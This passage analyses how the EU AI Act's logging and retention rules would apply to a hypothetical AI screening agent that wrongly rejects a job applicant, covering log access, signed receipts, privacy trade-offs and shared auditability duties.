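The applicant could check very little herself. The employer has to tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about applicants. She can complain to an authority and request her personal data under data protection law, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But none of the articles on logging and oversight entitles her to see the log, so she may be unable to compare the employer's explanation with the record. If the employer says she had no forklift licence, she can use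 her CV to show that this is wrong, but not how the mistake happened.

The employer could probably trace the mistake if it has the log and the log covers page counts. But if the agent runs on the software company's servers, the log may be there too. Article 19 requires the software company to keep the log but not to give the employer a copy, so the employer should settle its access to the log in the contract before it buys the agent.

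The company that supplies the underlying language model may also have a record of the text it received about each applicant. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and technical access they will give the provider. The European Union reworded this duty in 2026 and added fines for breaking it. The agreement could cover the model company's records, but the duty is meant to help the provider comply with the Act, and the employer isn't a party to the agreement.

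A regulator has the strongest position, because the employer must cooperate with it. The regulator would usually be a national authority, but if one company had developed both the model and the agent, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would supervise that company instead. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and order a company to keep data. A national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also obtain documents through the national authority.

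All these powers apply only to records that still exist. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. If the employer rejects the applicant on 10 January 2028 and treats six months as long enough, it can delete the log in July. An order in 2029 to retain data would come too late. The law also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that an employer should keep the log for at least as long as an applicant can bring a claim. An authority or a court would have to decide whether that argument succeeds.

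### A log that only its owner can vouch for

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, makes a more basic criticism. The post, by a developer of the signed-receipt tool Vaara, argues that a longer log doesn't help if the company under investigation wrote it. An outsider has to ask "can I believe this one without believing you". In one of the post's examples, a dispute arises eighteen months after the event, a year after an employer that kept its log for only six months would have deleted it.

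The paper proposes recording each action in a signed receipt with a published format, so that anyone can check the receipt with independently written software. The receipts are numbered, so the check fails if one is missing from the sequence.

The employer or the software company would still decide what to sign, as with other signed logs. In the forklift applicant's case, every receipt could be valid even if the log contained nothing about the second page. The website's copy of the CV and the model company's record of the text would be more useful because they come from outside the agent.

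Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". It doesn't mention signatures, outside records or verification by third parties, so its text doesn't support the author's claim that it also in effect requires records that a stranger can verify.

There is still a good case for a general logging duty, because the same article has to cover software that ranks applicants, recognises faces and controls medical devices. A list of fields that suits recruitment would be little use for an insulin pump, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act whenever the technology changed. Standards committees can write separate rules for different systems and revise them more easily. The one list of fields in Article 12 suggests lawmakers can be precise when they have a narrow use in mind.

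This approach leaves companies not knowing what to build until the standards arrive, and the delay has already helped push back the duties for recruitment systems by 16 months. Some requirements don't depend on the technology, so lawmakers could have included them without waiting for a standard. The Act could have required every high-risk system to record the name of the person who reviewed a decision, and its deployer to identify at least one relevant record that the operator can't edit.

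### Long retention and applicants' privacy

A log that could settle the dispute also holds the work histories of 280 people the employer didn't hire. Some CVs mention an illness or a disability. Data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and the European Union confirms in the amended Act that this law applies to data handled under the Act. So an employer can't cite the words "at least six months" to justify keeping every CV for years.

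One remedy is to store a hash in place of the content. Zhao's sample log entries, for example, record the hash of an email attachment instead of the document. If the employer keeps the hash of the forklift applicant's CV and deletes the file, the applicant can later supply her own copy, and a match would show that the licence was in the file she sent. But if she has saved the file again, the hash may differ even though the text is the same. The hash also can't show what text the agent extracted from the file, so the employer would have to repeat the extraction with the same version of the software. And as with email addresses, it is easy to guess a short entry such as a name from its hash.

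Another option is to limit who can open the log and to record each time somebody does. This protects applicants from curious staff, but someone who breaks into the system can still get all 300 CVs. The employer also still decides who has access.

The employer can also set an expiry date for each record and suspend deletion when somebody complains. This helps an applicant who suspects a mistake early, but it works badly for discrimination that appears only across many decisions. For example, an agent might give lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, when many of those gaps were due to illness. No single applicant could detect this, and the employer might have deleted the data needed to prove it by the time a pattern emerged.

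The amended Act lets companies use sensitive data, such as health data, to find and correct bias where strictly necessary. They may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outside auditor may therefore have to accept the employer's own calculation of bias.

A sensible compromise would be to keep the full text until applicants can no longer bring a claim, and then keep only the score, the version of the criteria, the page count and the hash. These are still personal data if the employer can link them to an applicant, so they need a deletion date too. But they reveal much less than a CV, and the page count alone would have exposed the mistake in this case.

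### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes auditability among ten principles, alongside others such as traceable identity and human oversight. The report describes responsibility for these risks as shared by developers, deployers, cloud platform providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make agents trustworthy alone.

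Under such a division, the screening agent's developer could build it to log how many pages it read, and the employer could record what the recruiter checked. If several agents share the work, the company that runs the *orchestrator*, the software that assigns their tasks, could record which agent read the CV and which sent the rejection. The cloud company could record calls to the model in a log that neither the developer nor the employer can edit.

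The consensus has no legal force. Bengio and colleagues caution that some of the practices are much better established than others, and that multi-agent systems are still being researched. The Act doesn't require a cloud company to keep such a record merely because a screening agent runs on its servers, so an employer that wants one in 2028 will have to ask for it in a contract.
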